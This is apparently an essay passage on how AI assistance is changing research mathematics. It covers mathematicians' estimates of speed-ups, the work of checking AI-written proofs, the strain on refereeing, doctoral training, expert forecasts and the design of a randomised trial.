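Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan estimated in August that AI was speeding up his research by no more than about 15 per cent (*Large Language Models in Math*, 2026). It wrote code for examples, drew diagrams and found papers in a fraction of the usual time, but those jobs had never taken up much of his week. By the formula above, if AI makes a set of tasks ten times faster and the whole job only 15 per cent faster, those tasks took up about 14 hours in every 100. His research was limited mainly by his own understanding, which depends largely on how long he has spent thinking.

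Pixton also used AI to check whether he had missed something simple, and it was good at this. It was less useful for solving his problems, many of which ask for a good formula or a nice description rather than a proof or disproof.

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in July 2026. They most often mentioned using AI to learn techniques from unfamiliar fields. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help, but he now uses AI to find the right resources. He also uses it to fill gaps in proofs, but only after he has decided on the project's subject and methods. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez had ChatGPT construct a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by fixed rules) with special properties as part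 of a larger project.

Earlier accounts describe a similar division of labour. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) found AI most helpful with long routine calculations, which its authors thought were often easier to check than to do. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) also reports that AI saved hours or days on algebra, but the models of that time made plausible errors in signs and indices and could not reliably tell whether a proof was valid. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind gave a more elaborate assistant to a few mathematicians, some of whom made discoveries with it while others found it less effective.

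*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied scientists in general, analysing over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of requests. In a survey, 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had enrolled in the plan, and the study came from OpenAI.

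Self-reports are weak evidence of a speed-up. On an Epoch AI podcast in January 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said he suspected that many people were misreporting how much AI helped them, because a new tool is fun to use. He doubted that better literature search gave a gain of more than a percentage point or two, and asked whether finding a lemma faster helps much if the bottleneck is having a good idea. Models have improved enormously since then, but his question still applies.

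### The work of checking

The less favourable columns of the table look most realistic for checking. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told Johnson that it takes "quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right" when AI writes a proof. Pixton once asked a model to prove a statement he cared about, using an approach he had suggested. The first of the proof's four steps contained a small observation he had missed, but the other three relied on believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair them, then gave up and found a better argument himself. He now often leaves long AI proofs unchecked, particularly when they answer a side question.

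Bad papers have also become harder to reject. Litt counted 12 or 13 arXiv papers in algebraic geometry in September and October 2025 that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, in the title or abstract. All but one were nonsense. He used to find the nonsense in such a paper in about ten seconds, but when the introduction was fluent and AI-written, he had to read on for several minutes.

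If the number of referees stays fixed, an increase in submissions can overwhelm them. Suppose a field's referees can handle 400 papers a month and authors start submitting 743. The backlog grows by 343 papers a month, and after a year it contains more than ten months of work. Journals could respond by reviewing less carefully or rejecting more papers unread, but either response would make publication a less reliable sign of quality.

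AI can take over some of the checking too. Lean can check formal proofs, and Litt expects models to help check ordinary papers. Referees could then spend more time judging novelty and significance. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that these need separate evidence. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) sees editors moving towards judging primarily the quality of the mathematics itself.

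### Starting a doctorate

*A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, May 2026) describes the model producing PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical input from Gowers. The result extended work by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT. Gowers judged it a "perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD" (quoted in Haggstrom, *A paradigm shift in mathematics*), though it relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. Doctoral students often begin with a fairly gentle problem that nobody has got round to solving. Gowers concluded that training new students had become harder, because they would now have to prove something that AI can't.

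Computational Complexity's *Centaur Math* (2026) recalls that students who worried about competing with stars such as Richard Karp and Avi Wigderson were once told that even stars have limited time and leave many problems alone. That reassurance is hard to apply to an AI model that can run as thousands of copies.

A student who solved a gentle problem used to come away with both a small theorem and better training. AI can now prove the theorem, but the student doesn't get the training. If supervisors stop setting such problems, fewer people will learn to judge ideas and check proofs, skills that become more valuable as AI makes proofs easier to produce. Supervisors could still set problems that AI can solve and ask students to work without it, much as schools teach arithmetic despite calculators. But students need publications to get jobs. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch,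 2026) suggests relying more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring, which would let students get credit for understanding a result that AI could also have proved.

### What mathematicians expect

Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, expects AI to continue to complement mathematicians. He told reporters that people will come up with new theories and frameworks while AI does some of the technical details, and that as AI improves, mathematicians will "redefine what are technical details". This has some precedent. Jordan Ellenberg wrote in 2014 that computers had already taken over many calculations that once counted as research, and that mathematicians had moved on to other problems. Slijepcevic (2026, *Letter to young mathematicians*) believes that mathematicians are more needed than at any time in history, and Lozano-Robledo (2026, *What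 should we tell our students?*) advises students to keep studying mathematics.

The historical argument's weakness is that earlier computers automated a few narrow tasks and left people better at all the others. Jacob Tsimerman, who also won a Fields Medal in July and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at what professional mathematicians currently do. He told Understanding AI that people had repeatedly made the same mistake, saying first that AI would never do mathematics and then that it would never get beyond contest problems. His argument is a good reason to distrust any permanent list of tasks that only people can do, but it doesn't show when AI will be able to do the next one.

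Some forecasts of how quickly AI would replace mathematicians have been too fast. *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes Bartosz Naskręcki's prediction in August that AI would solve about 99 per cent of current questions by the end of 2026. At the end of October, 51 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős were still unsolved. Those problems were chosen to be hard, but the prediction covered nearly all current questions.

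Other mathematicians think both forecasts put too much weight on proving theorems. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University told The Washington Post, in *This may be the first academic profession*, that a proof nobody understands doesn't become part of the literature. William Thurston made a similar argument from his own experience in 1994. Early in his career he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He was less successful at explaining the ideas, and other mathematicians left the field.

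Terence Tao argued at the July congress that solving problems, understanding the world and building a community used to go together, so nobody had to rank them, but that AI can now advance one at the expense of the others. On this view, AI could make mathematics worse off by solving its problems. In an essay, Litt imagined a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides to explain them, and thought mathematicians would be thrilled and get straight to work. In August he told The Washington Post that AI might instead leave a world with no high-quality research and no human expertise, though he thought this unlikely.

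Much of the difference between Litt's two worlds is in the quality of the guides, so ability still matters even if the aim is understanding. Pixton found models poor at explaining papers, because they either included too many unimportant details or cut so much that the summary was wrong or meaningless. Models that explained papers better would help people understand more, but they might also take over work that Deng expects mathematicians to keep.

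Mathematicians can also use the goal of understanding as an excuse to protect their jobs. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

### Why ability scores cannot settle it

Even perfect measurements of endurance, creativity and new ideas would leave large gaps in a forecast of mathematicians' work, including the cost of using AI. A system that can solve a problem for $10,000 may compete with a professor on a famous conjecture, but not on a minor question that merits only an afternoon of the professor's time.

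To trust a theorem, a user may need someone who understands the proof and will answer for it. A company that relies on a theorem to protect its customers' data might accept a Lean certificate for the logic but still pay an expert to confirm that the theorem covers its actual system. Two AI systems with equal scores could therefore leave people different amounts of work, depending on how easy their proofs are to read.

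Universities also employ mathematicians to teach, and funders can change the number of research jobs for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Understanding AI mentions a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. If politicians believe AI has replaced mathematicians, they may cut jobs before AI can do their work.

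Demand is the hardest to predict. When proofs become cheaper, engineers and scientists may ask for many that they wouldn't have paid for before, and people may have to turn these practical questions into mathematical ones. But demand for pure mathematics comes largely from other mathematicians, whose time to read is limited. Bubeck says participants at OpenAI's August meeting discussed a future like museum curation, in which people select from what AI discovers. In that future, many results might never be selected, and the number of mathematicians needed might not grow in step with the number of results.

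### A randomised trial

Researchers could directly measure AI's effect on working mathematicians, but no randomised trial of AI assistance in research mathematics seems to exist. The closest work is a controlled study in which participants formalized known problems and proofs with and without AI, a much narrower task than research.

A study of programmers shows why a trial is worth running. In 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers had chosen from their own projects. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent of the time. The slowdown is out of date because the tools were from early 2025, but the study shows how unreliable such impressions can be.

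In a mathematical version, each participant could supply pairs of problems from their own research that look about equally hard. A coin toss would decide which problem in each pair they could use AI on. They would log their hours on searching, proving, checking and writing, and the researchers would count unfinished problems as well as solved ones. Referees would judge the results without knowing which papers had involved AI. They would also record their own hours, because AI could otherwise appear to save time by moving work from authors to referees.

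The size of the trial needed depends on how large the effect is. Suppose the time a problem takes typically varies by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, even among problems that look equally hard. The trial would need about 33 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that AI doubles the speed. Detecting a 15 per cent gain like Pixton's would take about 800 pairs. At a week per problem, that is more than 30 years of one person's work. A modest trial could therefore test for the dramatic gains some people expect, but not for small ones.

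The trial should measure understanding as well as speed. A month later, each participant could be asked to explain their proofs to a specialist and adapt them to a slightly different problem without AI. If the AI group finished twice as many problems but could adapt only half as many of the proofs, it would have produced more results but understood them less well. For new doctoral students, the follow-up would need to last years, and the models in the trial would be obsolete by then. Students might also reasonably refuse to give up AI for that long.

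A trial of individuals would also not detect effects on the whole field. If fifty mathematicians each wrote twice as many papers, referees would have barely more to review, but if the whole profession did so, the number of papers to review would double. Journals could study refereeing separately by giving referees an AI-written check of a random half of submissions and recording how long each review takes and how many errors the referees miss.
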